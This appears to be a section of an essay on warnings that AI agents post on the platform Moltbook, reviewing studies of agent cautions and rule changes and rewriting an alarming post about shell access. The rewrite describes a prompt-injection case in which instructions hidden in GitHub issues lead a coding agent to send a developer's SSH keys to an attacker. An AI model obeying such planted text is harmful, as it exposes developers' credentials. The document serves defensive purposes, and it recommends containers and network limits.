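Agents also write warnings to each other. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. It counted a post as potentially risky if it contained words that prompt action, such as "run," "must" or "steps," and 18.4% of posts did. A larger share of the comments on these posts than on other posts contained cautionary words such as "unsafe" or "risky."

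Manik and Wang see this as a sign that agents enforce norms without human supervision. But their word list doesn't measure danger, since it includes "use" and could classify a recipe as risky. They also didn't observe whether any agent followed an instruction or changed its behavior after a caution.

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 1.3 million posts and found no evidence that agents enforce norms. They also found that 91.4% of agents that posted never returned to their own threads, so most warnings probably never reached the agent that needed them.

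Changes to Moltbook's rules had much larger effects. After it limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of actions they took in that time fell by 88%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work, while agents ignore general advice until it becomes a step in their checklist. But the evidence for the checklist is weak. After Moltbook made upvoting a step, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. For a dangerous action, limiting what the agent can do is therefore safer than asking it to be careful.

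### Rewriting an alarming post

The following post is invented but resembles many real warnings. It is about agents with access to the shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer.

> STOP giving AI agents shell access!!! They WILL steal your keys and wipe your machine. If you use `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, you deserve what's coming.

The danger is real, but readers can't tell whether it applies to them, and the only remedy is to give up a feature that makes agents useful. Here is a possible rewrite:

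Coding agents can leak developers' SSH keys. Developers are at risk if their agent runs commands without asking, can read their keys, and reads text from strangers, such as GitHub issues. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, and an agent that follows them could send the keys to the attacker. To reduce the risk, developers can run the agent in a container that has only the project folder and none of their keys, and block all connections except to the AI provider and the sites they need. This setup guide explains how ([link]). To check that it worked, they can run `ls ~/.ssh` and `ssh-add -l` inside the container, neither of which should list any keys, and `curl https://example.com`, which should fail. The agent can still delete files in the project folder, so developers should back them up first.

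The `ssh-add` command is there because some programming environments automatically share the owner's keys with a container. The rewrite still describes a frightening consequence, since fear appeals do more good than harm on average. The other changes have varying support:

| Change | Evidence for it | What is untested or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| States who is at risk | Developers often dismissed dependency alerts that they thought didn't apply to them | Untested for agents. Explaining the attack made letters about exposed server information less effective |
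| Replaces "WILL" with "could" | People respond less to sources that have often been wrong | Untested for warnings to developers |
| Gives a remedy that lets people keep using the agent | Fear appeals worked better when they included a remedy, and most developers who got a warning with secure code fixed their programs | Untested for agents. The programming experiment didn't separate the warning from the code |
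| Includes commands to check the result | Website owners who used a checking tool fixed the problem more often | Untested for agents. Another experiment found no significant benefit from offering a tool |
| Removes the insult | Harsh criticism made some developers less willing to work with a reviewer | No experiment has isolated the effect of tone on fixes |
| Has a short title and puts the details behind a link | Developers in focus groups preferred this format | Its effect on behavior is untested, and some people distrust links from strangers |

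Where the warning appears may matter more than any of these changes. Someone who reads the post online has to remember it the next time they set up an agent. If the same text appeared during installation, they would see it while choosing what the agent can access. Facebook's experience showing warnings during code review suggests this would help, but nobody seems to have tested it with agents.
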